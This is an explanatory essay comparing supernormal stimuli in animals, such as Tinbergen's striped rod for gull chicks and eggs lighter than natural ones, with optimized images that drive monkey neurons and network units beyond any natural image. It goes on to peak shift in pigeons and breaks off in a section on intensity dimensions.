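# Supernormal stimuli and images optimized to drive neurons

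## Two findings about exaggerated responses

A supernormal stimulus is an object or signal that draws a stronger response from an animal than the natural stimulus does. In the best-known example, the biologist Niko Tinbergen found around 1950 that herring gull chicks peck more at a painted rod than at a model of their parent's head.

Decades later, recordings from single brain cells showed something similar. In a January 2019 preprint, *Evolving super stimuli for real neurons using deep generative networks*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues describe a neuron in a macaque monkey's visual cortex that fired more to pictures from a computer search than to any of 2,550 natural images, including animals, food, faces and line drawings. Such pictures are optimized images, which a search procedure alters step by step to raise the response of one chosen neuron or one chosen unit in an artificial network.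 The optimized images did not depict anything in particular, whereas half of the ten natural images that drew the strongest responses showed a monkey's head and torso.

In both cases, the strongest response was to something the animal would never meet outside a laboratory. But Tinbergen counted pecks, which are acts of a whole animal and usually bring it food, while Ponce and colleagues counted electrical pulses from one cell in a monkey that only had to hold its gaze steady.

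### Chicks, neurons and units

A herring gull chick starts pecking at the red spot near the tip of its parent's bill as soon as it hatches, and the pecking prompts the parent to regurgitate food. The response is innate, so the chick needs no training. Scientific American's *Extreme Function* recounts that chicks peck just as intently at a bill with no gull attached. Ethologists call the part of a situation that sets off a response its releasing stimulus. For the chick, this is something like a long, thin object with red near the end, and an artificial object could exaggerate those features beyond what any gull has.

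Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and a neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes per second. Ponce and colleagues counted the spikes between 70 and 200 milliseconds after a picture appeared and subtracted the background rate. The picture's position matters because each visual neuron has a receptive field, the part of the visual field where a stimulus can change the neuron's firing.

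Signals from the eye reach the cortex at area V1, at the back of the brain, and pass through V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex, on the lower side of the temporal lobe. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) summarizes the textbook account of what drives each stage. V1 neurons respond to small edges at particular angles. V4 neurons respond to curves, fragments of shape and patches of colour. Further along, some regions respond more to faces than to other objects, and others respond more to scenes and buildings. Receptive fields grow larger from one stage to the next.

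Individual neurons are harder to describe than this. Wang and Ponce (2026) point out in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* that one neuron may fire strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. Even V1 neurons often fire more to particular natural images than we would expect if they were just edge detectors. An experimenter who picks test pictures by hand could easily miss what the images that excite a neuron have in common.

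An image-recognition network is a computer program made of many simple elements, called units, arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up and applies a simple function to the total. The result is the unit's activation. The first layer takes in the pixels of a picture, and the last has one unit for each category the network can name, such as "bell pepper". Training adjusts the weights until the network labels photographs correctly. Like many papers, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) uses "neuron", "cell" and "unit" interchangeably, which is confusing when comparing networks with animals, whose neurons are living cells.

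Gull chicks, neurons and units all have some mechanism whose response rises with certain features of the input. We can call any such mechanism a "detector" without assuming anything about what it detects.

### Searching for an input

Once a response is measured as a number, researchers can search for the input that makes it largest. There are too many possible inputs to try them all. A grid of 100 by 100 pixels, each black or white, allows about 10^3010 different pictures (a 1 followed by 3,010 zeros), according to *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* (Ponce, Xiao and colleagues, 2019), the published version of the January preprint.

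For an artificial unit the usual answer is activation maximization. Write a(x) for the unit's activation on picture x. The weights stay fixed, and the procedure changes the picture to make a(x) as large as it can. It starts from random noise and repeats one small step many times:

new x = x + ε · ∂a/∂x

The derivative ∂a/∂x gives, for each pixel, how much the activation would rise or fall if that pixel became slightly brighter. The small number ε sets the step size. Ordinary training uses the same kind of derivative to change the weights rather than the image.

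Nobody can compute that derivative for a living neuron, so Ponce and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which needs only the responses. They showed the monkey 40 pictures, kept the ten that drew the most firing, made 30 new ones by mixing and randomly altering the more successful ones, and went round again for up to 250 generations. (The algorithm worked on short numerical codes, which a second network turned into pictures.)

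Both procedures search for stronger responses from a starting point, so the best picture they find may not be the best possible. Ponce and colleagues leave open whether a given neuron has a single best picture.

Whether a response is stronger than any natural one also depends on which natural stimuli are chosen for comparison. *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* (2019) explicitly uses the 1,431,167 photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, as the natural stimuli for artificial units. For one example unit, the highest activation produced by any of these photographs was 40.55, while the optimized image produced 72.42. The paper divides an image's activation by the natural maximum to get its relative activation, here about 1.8, and calls any image with a relative activation above 1 a "super stimulus". More images would qualify if the set of photographs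 were smaller or activated the unit less strongly.

### Who has made the comparison

Before the monkey experiments, *The Science of Art* (Ramachandran and Hirstein, 1999) proposed a theory of why people enjoy pictures, based partly on an effect seen in rats. A rat rewarded for choosing a 3:2 rectangle over a square will respond even more to a longer, thinner rectangle, such as 4:1. This effect is called peak shift. After an animal learns to tell a rewarded stimulus from an unrewarded one, it responds most strongly to a stimulus that differs from the unrewarded one in the same way as the rewarded one, but by more. Ramachandran and Hirstein argued that caricatures work the same way, by exaggerating whatever distinguishes a face from the average.

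They then proposed a neural explanation for the pecking of Tinbergen's gull chicks. Cells in the chick's visual system might follow the rule "more red contour the better", in which case a stick with three red stripes would excite them more than a bill with one red spot. They had no recordings from gulls to support this guess, but it led them to propose an experiment. Some cells in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex respond to one particular face. They suggested showing such a cell a caricature of that face to see whether it responds even more vigorously to the "superstimulus". This proposal, which extended the idea from a chick's pecking to the firing of a single cell, appeared in print twenty years before the preprint by Ponce and colleagues.

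The rat and chick examples differ because the rat's preference comes from training and the chick's does not. Ramachandran's later article in *Scientific American* separates them, reserving "peak shift" for the exaggeration of an identifiable feature and using "gull chick principle" for cases where no obvious feature is exaggerated and the response depends on quirks of neural wiring. Spillmann (2007), in *Artists and Vision Scientists*, raised the more basic objection that only a few of the artistic techniques on Ramachandran and Hirstein's list excite areas of the brain more strongly than natural stimuli do. The objection is fair because the 1999 paper proposed measurements but reported none.

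*Sensory Optimization* (Evans, 2019) also bases a theory of art on the comparison, but starts from artificial networks. Evans writes that optimized images resemble the superstimuli of animal behaviour research because both are "simplified, off-distribution inputs that cause intense activation", where "off-distribution" means unlike the training photographs. A network trained only to recognize objects, with almost no art in its training, can therefore be used to generate pictures that people find art-like. Evans infers that humans needed no special instinct for art, only good vision and enough general intelligence to search by trial and error. On this theory, artists are people who search for objects that strongly stimulate their own visual systems. The search is the theory's weak point, because artists cannot measure how active their neurons are. Evans concedes that it is unclear whether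 people are aware of this activity even subconsciously, and suggests that they rely on substitutes, such as how typical of its kind an object looks.

The most direct argument from gulls to neurons is in a short commentary, *Face neurons and super-normal stimuli* by Bhalla (2022), on experiments by Bardon and colleagues. Bhalla begins in the 1950s, when David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were projecting slides to cats and found by accident that some cells responded best to the straight edge of a slide as it went into the projector. Their work led to a picture of vision as a hierarchy, in which cells for edges feed cells for angles, and so on up to whole objects. Bhalla gives two reasons for caution about this picture. First, if cells became ever more specific, you would need one for your grandmother smiling and lit from the side, and others for grandmothers you will never meet. Second, the stimulus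 a cell responds to most strongly may be a poor guide to its function. In 1988 Sidney Lehky and Terrence Sejnowski trained a small network to judge whether a surface bulged outward or inward, and found that units in its middle layers had come to respond to oriented edges, even though the task was not to detect edges.

Bhalla then asks whether face-responsive neurons respond to faces as a category or to visual features that faces happen to have. Researchers already knew that these neurons fire somewhat to round objects, but that does little to answer the question, because one can always say that the neuron weakly recognizes the round object as a degraded face. Bhalla argues that the way to settle this is to find an object that is not a face but drives the neuron at least as strongly as a face does. He cites the gulls as a precedent for thinking that such objects exist. If a neuron responds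 in this exaggerated way to a non-face, then it responds to a combination of features rather than to "faceness". Bardon and colleagues used the search method of Ponce and colleagues to make such images, and people mostly did not call them faces.

The logic is sound, but it depends on who decides what counts as a non-face. Bhalla acknowledges this problem, since the neurons were in monkeys but the judges were human. He adds that perception involves many levels of the brain, so one cell's firing cannot stand in for it. The gull findings show only that one kind of animal can respond strongly to something that is not a bill. They give no reason to think that a chick's pecking and a monkey's face neuron work alike.

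Bhalla ends by wondering whether the face-finding software in phone cameras also has units with "super-face" stimuli, and what these would look like to a person. Ponce and colleagues had already published a partial answer for units in general. They tested their method on an image-recognition network before turning to monkeys, and most of the resulting images activated their target units more than any of over 1.4 million photographs did.

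These accounts are not fully reliable on the gull experiment itself. The stick is brown with three red stripes in Ramachandran and Hirstein, yellow with three red stripes in Scientific American, and has one exaggerated red dot in Bhalla. All of them compare it with a real bill, but Tinbergen used a model. The stick's markings matter because a bigger dot exaggerates a feature of the parent gull, whereas three stripes don't appear on any gull.

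Other authors have used the term without discussing the gull research. The January 2019 preprint has "super stimuli" in its title and suggests, near the end, that its images may be more effective for a neuron "than anything the animal would ever encounter". This resembles ethologists' descriptions of supernormal stimuli, but the main reference list includes no ethologist. When the paper appeared in the journal *Cell* that May, the phrase was no longer in the title, though the results still used it for artificial units.

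Bladon and Bent extend the word further. They used TRIBE v2, a network that predicts activity across the human cortex, to search for a picture that would raise its prediction for a face-responsive region. The predicted response was about four times that for a photograph of a face. They call this "the classic feature-visualization super-stimulus phenomenon", and the works they cite for it concern networks and neurons, not animal behaviour. They did not measure any brain's response to the picture, and their natural maximum comes from two pictures, the photograph and a line drawing, compared with 2,550 for the monkey neuron.

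Some researchers avoid the word "supernormal". *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* uses the term "most exciting inputs", which implies nothing about nature. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* uses "prototype", which means a model example of something, whereas a supernormal stimulus goes beyond the thing it resembles. But the same paper cites an idea that would suit an ethologist, Horace Barlow's proposal that vision is organized around motifs of "particular key significance for the animal".

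### What has to be settled

It is unclear whether the same mechanism explains both findings. Natural selection shaped the chick's response over generations of real parents, while training on photographs shaped the responses of a network's units. Both might still respond most to something unnatural for the same reason, perhaps one that applies to almost any detector. If so, the similarity would be real, but we would learn little from it about gulls or monkeys in particular.

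A stronger response is not necessarily an error. A detector measures one thing, its proxy, and its response is relied on to indicate another, its target. For the chick, the proxy is something like red on a long thin shape and the target is a parent with food, so pecking at a rod is fairly clearly a mistake. A neuron's strong firing at a strange picture is not by itself a mistake of this kind. Something else in the brain would have to use that firing to produce a mistaken percept or action. Bladon and Bent caution that a high predicted response does not mean that their model treats the picture as a face in any everyday sense.

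Optimized stimuli may also reveal what a detector responds to. Bhalla takes the optimized stimulus as evidence that face neurons respond to features. Ponce and colleagues take theirs as consistent with neurons that respond to abstract dimensions along which objects differ, rather than to the objects themselves. Both interpretations depend on the extreme case being informative about ordinary ones. For the neuron described at the start of this comparison, the search repeatedly produced a brown shape topped by a smaller pinkish one with dark spots. That pattern might be what the neuron responds to in a monkey's head and torso, or it might drive the neuron in a way that no monkey does.

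## Supernormal stimuli in animals

The gull chick's rod may have more of something that real bills have, or it may work in some other way. The same question applies to the brown and pink shape that excited the monkey neuron. With chicks, an experimenter can test the rod's features separately to see which ones matter, and the results are more complicated than the textbook story.

### What counts as supernormal

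Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, a doctoral thesis from Cardiff University, defines a supernormal response as one in which altering a natural stimulus makes an animal respond more strongly. Most alterations have the opposite effect. Write R(s) for the strength of the response to a stimulus s, and n for the natural stimulus for that response. Then s is supernormal if

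R(s) > R(n)

when the animal meets both under the same conditions.

R has to be one particular response, because an animal may rank the same objects differently when it is doing something else. *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (Tinbergen, 1948) gives the example of the grayling butterfly. Courting males chase passing females, and they chased paper butterflies of every colour equally keenly. But when the same males were looking for flowers, they strongly preferred yellow and blue, and ignored red, green and thirty shades of grey.

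The natural stimulus n has to be whatever normally sets off the response. A robin defending its territory will attack a bundle of red breast feathers but ignore a complete stuffed young robin, whose breast is brown. This shows that red matters a great deal. But the natural target of the attack is a red-breasted rival, so the feathers would be supernormal only if they provoked attack more strongly than a rival does, and this comparison doesn't test that.

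Natural stimuli also vary. The red spot on an adult gull's bill may be small and pale or large and bright. Ross-Smith found that chicks pecked about equally at medium and large spots. Because real adults have spots of both sizes, a model with a large spot would not be supernormal even if it drew more pecks than an average gull.

It also helps to name the dimension along which s differs from n, such as length, darkness or the number of stripes. Some preferences may continue up to the most extreme value anyone can produce, while others peak slightly beyond the natural value and then decline.

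Testing stimuli "under the same conditions" is the hardest requirement to meet. Tinbergen warned that a male stickleback (a small fish) stays aggressive for several minutes after fighting a convincing dummy, so it attacks a poor dummy shown next more than it otherwise would. A very strongly motivated animal may respond to almost anything. Animals also lose interest in things they have seen too often, which mattered in the most famous gull experiment.

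### The striped rod

In 1950 Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck published experiments in which they showed newly hatched herring gull chicks a series of slightly altered model heads. A model with a long, narrow bill drew more pecks than one with a normal bill, but the object that drew the most pecks looked nothing like a gull. Ross-Smith describes it as a long, thin, red rod with three white rings near its pointed tip. Later retellings that describe brown and yellow sticks with red stripes have the colours wrong. Tinbergen and Perdeck did not test the difference statistically.

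They explained it by the chick's view of its parent. A chick crouching in the nest may first see the bill from below, where the bill looks narrow and the spot looks like a long red streak. If chicks hatch ready to peck at something like that, a thin red rod has more of those features than a bill seen from the side. They suggested that the white rings worked by adding contrast.

Ross-Smith thought nobody had tested this explanation, so she tested it on lesser black-backed gulls, close relatives of herring gulls. She hatched 31 chicks in an incubator so that they had never seen a parent. She showed each chick three objects in random order, for 30 seconds each: a flat card model of a gull's head from the side, another of the head from below, and a red rod 3 mm thick with three white stripes. On average, the chicks pecked the rod 21.7 times, the side view 17.1 times and the view from below 16.2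 times.

The rod's advantage was statistically significant. But if Tinbergen and Perdeck were right, the view from below should have done better than the side view, and it didn't. The chicks did aim better at the view from below, missing the red spot with only 11% of their pecks, compared with 19% for the side view, where many went to the eye. The rod's advantage also grew over the chicks' first forty hours or so, which is odd if the preference exists to help with the first feed.

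A card head seems to be an adequate substitute for a real gull's head in tests of day-old chicks. In an earlier experiment with chicks from wild nests, Ross-Smith found no significant overall difference in pecking between a flat card head, a solid model and the head of a real adult. Heavier chicks, which were presumably older, responded more to the realistic versions.

The size of the rod's advantage is harder to determine. Ross-Smith used the same kinds of rod and card head in two further experiments, alongside different sets of other objects.

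| Other objects in the experiment | Chicks | Pecks at rod in 30 s | Pecks at normal head in 30 s | Rod ÷ head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head seen from below | 31 | 21.7 | 17.1 | 1.27 |
| Heads with one of the rod's features | 22 | 20.9 | 10.4 | 2.01 |
| Heads with three of the rod's features | 22 | 22.0 | 20.1 | 1.09 |

From the second experiment to the third, the rod's score hardly changed, but the score for the normal head nearly doubled. The rod was twice as effective as the head in the second experiment, but the difference between them was not statistically significant in the third. Ross-Smith suggests that seeing so many attractive objects raised the chicks' general level of pecking. The rod's score may have had little room to rise because the chicks were already pecking at the rod about as fast as they would peck at anything. The direction of the effect is the same in all three experiments,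 but its size varies, so no single number measures how supernormal the rod is.

The second experiment also shows which features matter. Ross-Smith took the normal head, which drew 10.4 pecks, and gave it one feature of the rod at a time. Three white stripes across the spot raised the score to 17.1. Swapping the colours, so that the bill was red and the spot yellow, gave 13.9, which was not significantly better than the normal head. Doubling the length of the bill (11.1) or making it as thin as the rod (10.5) made little difference.

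In a separate test, she offered ten chicks two strips of red card side by side, one plain and one with three white stripes. When the stripes were 3 mm wide, the chicks pecked 16.3 times at the striped card and 1.4 times at the plain one.

This is hard to reconcile with the view-from-below explanation, which predicts that length and thinness should matter most. When Ross-Smith tried rods from 1 to 12 mm thick on 54 chicks, pecking peaked at 3 to 4.5 mm, with 18.6 pecks, and fell to 13.3 for the thinnest rod, so thinner is not always better. The most powerful feature, the white stripes, does not appear on any gull's bill, so the rod can't simply be an exaggerated bill.

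The rod might be an exaggerated worm. Young chicks on Flat Holm, the island where Ross-Smith worked, eat reddish, segmented ragworms, and in her tests chicks chose food items that shared the rod's stripes, colour and thinness. She also cites a 1981 study by Conover and Miller, in which gull chicks made peeping calls at model heads but were fairly quiet while pecking hard at rods. Conover and Miller concluded that the chicks took the rods for food, not a parent. If that is right, the bill is the wrong natural stimulus, and the rod should be compared with a worm. The evidence is suggestive at best, and Ross-Smith accepts that she could not rule out Ramachandran's idea that the preference is an accident of the chick's nervous system with no function.

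### Other gulls and terns

The long, thin bill has mostly failed to act as a supernormal stimulus outside herring gulls. *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head* reports experiments that Hailman and his wife ran in June 1959 on an island off North Carolina. They took laughing gull chicks from their nests and moved painted cardboard heads in front of them for a minute each. The nine chicks shown different bill shapes averaged 26.8 pecks at the normal bill, 26.9 at one with a sharper tip, 20.7 at a very long and thin one, and about 10 at bills that were short or had rounded ends.

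The shape that was supernormal for herring gulls scored lower than the normal bill in this experiment, though not significantly. Only three of the nine chicks pecked more at it than at the normal bill. Hailman adds that black-headed gull chicks also peck at such a bill no more than at a normal one. He warns against making too much of differences between species, because the studies used different methods and chicks of different ages. His chicks ranged from newly hatched to nearly able to fly, so many had already learned what their parents looked like. Ross-Smith cites later work, including Hailman's, for supernormal pecking in laughing gulls, so the effect may well exist in that species even though this experiment does not show it.

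Arctic terns provide a clearer example. Adults have plain red beaks in the breeding season and black-tipped ones in winter. According to *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna Macrura*, chicks pecked more at a black-tipped beak than at a plain red one. The black-tipped beak is supernormal by the definition above, because chicks beg for food in summer, when their parents' beaks are plain red. But it also occurs naturally, since the parents' beaks will have black tips a few months later.

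Adding a contrasting spot to a beak also increased the tern chicks' pecking. This and the white stripes on the gull rod suggest that Tinbergen and Perdeck's passing remark about contrast was the most useful part of their explanation.

### The red patch

In the best-known gull experiment, in 1947, Tinbergen showed chicks model heads with a red, black, blue, white or yellow patch on a yellow bill. In the data he published in 1948, the chicks pecked more at the black patch than at the red one, as ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues point out in *Tinbergen revisited* (2009). Taken at face value, those data would make a black patch supernormal. Textbooks nevertheless cite the experiment as proof that chicks have an inborn preference for red.

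Tinbergen thought he had made a mistake by showing the red patch much more often than the others, so that the chicks had grown tired of it. According to a 2009 *Nature* news report by John Whitfield, reproduced in Talpa's *The red spot*, he then ran another experiment that compared red and black equally often, and the chicks preferred red. He used this result to calculate a correction factor and applied it to the original data, which reduced the apparent preference for the other colours. He explained this openly in a 1949 paper but did not mention the correction in *The Study of Instinct* (1951) or *The Herring Gull's World* (1953). Some time after 1953, in a Dutch article called *Zilvermeeuwennieuws* ("herring gull news"), Tinbergen referred readers to the 1948 article on chicks' tendency to peck at red objects.

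The discrepancy was discovered because Tinbergen left some of his papers and models behind when he moved from Leiden to Oxford. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of the Leiden biologist Carel ten Cate, recounts that ten Cate compared the old data sheets with the publications and found that they did not match. Ten Cate wrote that Tinbergen's accounts had become "more and more detached from the original data". Some of ten Cate's students then suggested repeating the experiment.

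Ten Cate and colleagues repeated Tinbergen's experiment in two versions, using replicas of the original models. In the first, they showed the red patch more often than the others, as Tinbergen had, and red again did not rank first. The chicks' interest in the red patch also fell disproportionately. In the second, they showed every colour equally often, which Tinbergen had never done with the full set. Red now ranked first, and the order of the other colours did not change.

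Tinbergen's guess was right and his corrected figures were roughly right, but he should have kept telling readers that he had corrected them. The preference for a red patch still holds after the correction, but the black patch can no longer be called supernormal. The correction does not affect the striped rod result, which came from a separate experiment.

The mistake matters for all research on supernormal stimuli. If researchers show the natural stimulus more often than the artificial ones, animals will tire of it first, and an ordinary object may then seem supernormal. Ross-Smith avoided this in her tests of the rod by showing each chick each object only once.

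Gull chicks strongly prefer to peck at a head with a red patch, but they also peck at one without it. In the 1930s, Friedrich Goethe compared two stuffed gull heads, one with the red patch painted over in yellow. Tinbergen reports that two chicks taken from the nest pecked 66 times at the normal head and 26 times at the one without red. Textbooks have made stronger claims than Tinbergen did. Macmillan's *Ethologists focused on the behavior of animals in their natural environment*, for example, states that the red dot was "necessary" for pecking.

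The same textbook mentions that a pencil with a red eraser drew more pecks than an accurate gull head with no red dot. All healthy herring gull parents have the dot, so this result doesn't show that the pencil was a supernormal stimulus. For that, it would have to draw more pecks than a head with the dot.

### Eggs

Ground-nesting birds will sit on many objects that are not eggs, which makes eggs convenient for experiments. Otto Koehler and Anna Zagarus published an early experiment of this kind in 1937, using ringed plovers, small shorebirds whose eggs have dark brown speckles on a light brown background. When offered artificial eggs with black speckles on white, the plovers preferred them to normal eggs. In *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, Ghirlanda and Enquist consider this only provisional evidence about contrast, because the experiment used just one kind of artificial egg.

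That one egg had a lighter background and darker speckles than a real egg, and both stood out more from the sandy nest. Any of these differences might have made it attractive. Ghirlanda and Enquist suggest testing a wider range of eggs, including one with light speckles on a dark background. If plovers simply liked strong contrast between speckles and shell, this reversed egg should attract them too.

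Gerard Baerends, a student of Tinbergen, was much more thorough. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, he decorated about two hundred fake eggs with different patterns in the 1950s and 1960s and tested gulls with them on the Dutch island of Terschelling. He also made glass, square and giant eggs. In one set of experiments, published with Rudolf Drent in 1982, the researchers put two dummy eggs on the rim of a herring gull's nest and watched which one it chose. Ghirlanda and Enquist report that gulls consistently chose the lighter of two greys, but did not reliably prefer white to darker shades. At least one colour was also more effective than the egg's natural colour. The preference for lightness therefore extends to eggs lighter than those a gull normally sees, but it seems to stop short of white.

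This looks inconsistent with Tinbergen and Booy's 1937 finding that blue, yellow, black and white eggs were equally effective at getting herring gulls to incubate, and that shape mattered more. The likely explanation is that the two studies tested different things. A gull may be willing to sit on an egg of almost any colour and still prefer one colour when it has to choose between two eggs. Tinbergen warned against treating the two kinds of test as interchangeable, because an animal offered two models at once does not always choose the stronger one.

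Red eggs were the exception, because herring gulls throw red objects out of their nests, for reasons nobody had worked out. When Tinbergen offered a gull a red wooden egg of normal size and shape, it repeatedly began to sit down, then stopped and pecked at the egg. If it managed to sit, it settled, because it was now responding to the feel of the egg and not its colour. The gull sat in response to the egg's shape but pecked in response to its colour, so whether the egg was a good stimulus depends on which response we measure.

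The most popular egg example, an oystercatcher trying to sit on an egg far too big for it, has weaker support. Ross-Smith lists oystercatchers and greylag geese among birds with supernormal preferences for eggs, but for both she cites only Tinbergen's 1951 book, the same one that presents the red patch result without the correction. For herring gulls, she also cites the experiments by Baerends and Drent. The oystercatcher story may well be true, but before relying on it we would want to know how many birds were tested, what sizes of egg they could choose from, and how often they picked the normal one.

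### Butterflies

When a female silver-washed fritillary flies, her wings flash, which attracts males. The German biologist Dietrich Magnus experimented with this in the 1950s. According to Ross-Smith, who cites a 1993 paper by Guilford and Dawkins, Magnus found that males responded more strongly when the flashes were more frequent than a real female produces.

The male's preference for faster flicker is potentially one of the best examples, because flicker rate is a single number with a natural value and a definite upper limit. Every eye has a rate above which separate flashes blur into a steady image, so any further increase makes no visible difference. If the male's attraction keeps increasing until the flashes blur, his rule is probably just "faster is better", limited only by his eyesight. If it peaks well below that point, he prefers a particular rate that happens to be higher than the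 female's. The second-hand summary gives neither the preferred rate nor the limit, so we can't tell from it which is true.

Male grayling butterflies show a similar preference for darker females. In experiments published in 1942, Tinbergen and his colleagues showed males paper females in different shades of grey, and the males chased the darker ones more often. Ghirlanda and Enquist cite this as a case where the response keeps rising across the whole range tested. The explanations for such effects, and for peak shift after training, apply to much more than butterflies.

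### Adding up cues

Besides preferring darker models, the graylings chased a paper female more often if she fluttered like a butterfly instead of gliding, and if she was closer. Tinbergen noticed that these features could substitute for one another. A white, gliding model did badly, but painting it dark improved it as much as making it flutter.

The zoologist Alfred Seitz had found the same thing in fighting cichlid fish. The intensity of the response depended on how many of the relevant features were present, and not on which ones. Tinbergen called this the rule of heterogeneous summation. "Heterogeneous" means that the features are of different kinds, such as a colour and a movement. He pictured the features as blocks stacked in a column:

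total = i + e₁ + e₂ + e₃

Here i is the animal's internal motivation and each e is the contribution of one external feature. The animal responds if the total is above a threshold, and responds more strongly as the total increases.

Hiding a male stickleback's red belly won't visibly change a female's behavior if his other features and her motivation are enough to pass the threshold for mating. The researcher Leiner found that females would still mate in red light, which hides the belly, and wrongly concluded that the belly had no function. Testing whether it matters requires weakening the other influences first.

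It also explains how an object that is very good in one respect and poor in several others can still do better than the real thing, as long as the gain from the exaggerated feature is greater than the loss from whatever is missing. A rod has no head or eyes, but Hailman notes that herring gull chicks don't care whether a bill has a head attached, so leaving it out doesn't reduce their response. Laughing gull chicks, however, gave a normal model 19.2 pecks a minute and a bill on its own only 7.1, so for them a bare rod starts at a large disadvantage.

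Ross-Smith checked whether the separate effects of the features added up to the effect of the complete rod, which has all four. Compared with the normal head, stripes added 6.7 pecks, red 3.6, length 0.6 and thinness 0.1, a total of about 11. This is close to the 10.5 extra pecks that the complete rod drew.

The same arithmetic fits her next experiment much less well. One model was long, thin and red but had no stripes, and it should have drawn about four more pecks than the normal head. It drew six fewer, 14.1 against 20.1. Ross-Smith thinks that chicks in this experiment were close to the most pecking they would do. This could explain why attractive features added little, but not why adding three of them reduced pecking. Perhaps a long, thin, red bill with a yellow spot lacks the contrast of a normal one, in which case the features affect each other and we can't score them separately.

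Hailman found a failure in the other direction. A bill alone drew 7.1 pecks a minute and a head alone drew 1.1, for a sum of 8.2, but the two together drew 19.2. Adding a head to a bill therefore raised the rate by 12.1 pecks a minute, far more than the head drew by itself.

Sometimes a feature's effect depends entirely on its relation to another feature. Nestling thrushes stretch up and gape at their parent's head, and Tinbergen and Kuenen tested what the nestlings treat as a head by attaching discs to a cardboard body. Tinbergen reports that the nestlings responded more to a 1 cm head than to a 3 cm head when the body was 4 cm across, but gaped at the larger head when the body was 8 cm across. Their response depended on the size of the head relative to the body, so it cannot be predicted by adding separate scores for head and body.

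So heterogeneous summation is a useful approximation for some sets of features but not for others. Summation also means that finding one very effective feature is not enough to show that an object is supernormal. Male sticklebacks courted a crude dummy with a swollen belly more intensely than a complete dead female with a normal belly. The belly is clearly a powerful cue, but the natural stimulus is a live female full of eggs, who also swims in a particular way. Tinbergen insisted on also testing the best dummy against the live animal, because if the live animal still draws a stronger response, the dummy must lack something that matters.

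## Why a detector can respond most to something it has never met

Heterogeneous summation explains how one strong feature can make up for several missing ones, but not why a feature should work better beyond its natural value, as when a herring gull prefers an egg lighter than the ones it normally sees. Psychologists have studied the same puzzle in animals they trained themselves. Unlike ethologists, they know which stimuli the animal has met and what happened when it responded.

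There are three main explanations. An animal that learns to tell two similar things apart may come to respond most to an exaggerated version of the one it favours. Sense organs respond more to stronger stimulation, and behaviour may do the same. Natural selection can correct only the mistakes animals make, so a strong response to something they never meet can persist. More than one explanation may apply to the same animal, but they lead to different predictions about which stimulus will produce the strongest response and how much stronger it will be.

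### Peak shift in pigeons

An animal that has learned to respond to one stimulus also responds to similar ones. Psychologists call this generalization, and they call a plot of the animal's responses against some property of the stimulus, such as wavelength, a generalization gradient.

Hanson ran the classic experiment on peak shift in 1959. He trained pigeons to peck at a key lit with green light of 550 nanometres (nm), which occasionally brought food. A control group received only this training, and when Hanson tested these birds with other wavelengths, they pecked most at 550 nm. For other birds, the green light (the rewarded stimulus, or S+) alternated with a second light (the unrewarded stimulus, or S−), and pecking at the second light never brought food. In a textbook chapter, the psychologist John Staddon reports that when S− was 570 nm, a greenish yellow, these pigeons pecked most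 at about 540 nm, on the opposite side of S+ from S−, although they had never received food for pecking at that colour.

Hanson used S− wavelengths of 555, 560, 570 and 590 nm. As Ghirlanda and Enquist read his data, the peak moved further from S+ when S− was closer to S+.

Kenneth Spence had published an explanation for such effects in 1937. Reward builds up a tendency to respond, which is strongest at S+ and spreads to similar stimuli in a bell-shaped curve. Going unrewarded builds up a tendency not to respond, which spreads around S− in the same way. The animal's response to a stimulus u is the difference between the two:

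r(u) = E(u) − I(u)

Suppose that the excitatory curve, E, and the inhibitory curve, I, both have a height of 1 and a standard deviation of 20 nm, with E centred on 550 nm and I on 570 nm. At 550 nm, E is 1 and I is 0.61, so the difference is 0.39. At 540 nm, E falls only to 0.88 while I falls to 0.32, so the difference rises to 0.56. At 530 nm, the difference is back down to 0.47. It peaks at about 539 nm, close to the peak Hanson found, though different widths would move the calculated peak.

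The shift happens because a bell curve is nearly flat at its top and steep on its sides. A small step from S+ away from S− therefore reduces excitation very little but inhibition a lot. If S− is far away, there is hardly any inhibition near S+, so the peak stays at S+.

Hanson's pigeons pecked more after discrimination training, but simple subtraction predicts a weaker response to S+ than there would have been without any S−. Staddon deals with this by adding competition for time. A pigeon can't peck the key while it is doing something else, so it does most of those other things while S− is lit, and they interfere less with pecking when S+ comes on. In his model, the pecking rate is still a weighted difference of two bell curves plus a constant, so the peak shift remains.

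There is also direct evidence for the inhibitory curve. In 1963 Honig and colleagues trained pigeons with a vertical line as S− and a blank key as S+. The further they then tilted the line from vertical, the more the birds pecked.

How pigeons are trained matters as well as what they learn. Staddon notes that if an experimenter presents S+ for an hour a day over several days, and then S− for a similar time, pigeons learn when to peck and when not to, but they show no peak shift. For peak shift to appear, the two stimuli have to alternate fairly quickly. Herbert Terrace trained pigeons with an S− that was at first so brief and so different from S+ that most birds never pecked at it. These birds learned the discrimination almost without errors and then showed no inhibitory gradient. They hardly pecked at any version of S−, so there may have been too little pecking to reveal a gradient. Staddon's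 explanation, however, is that they had never learned to do anything else in its presence.

Peak shift also occurs in species other than pigeons, though not always strongly. *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves* found that bumblebees visited the rewarded stimulus and its neighbour on the side away from S− about equally. The peak was flattened more than displaced, which would not make the neighbour supernormal. *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules* describes peak shift in people as emerging when a rule is hard to use. Someone who has worked out that "the greener one wins" can apply the rule to any green, so their responses need not fall off at the extreme.

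### Adding stimulation

Changing a light's wavelength while keeping its brightness roughly constant stimulates some receptors in the eye more and others less. Wavelength is a rearrangement dimension, because changing it redistributes a fairly constant amount of stimulation. Making the light brighter stimulates all the receptors more, so brightness is an intensity dimension.

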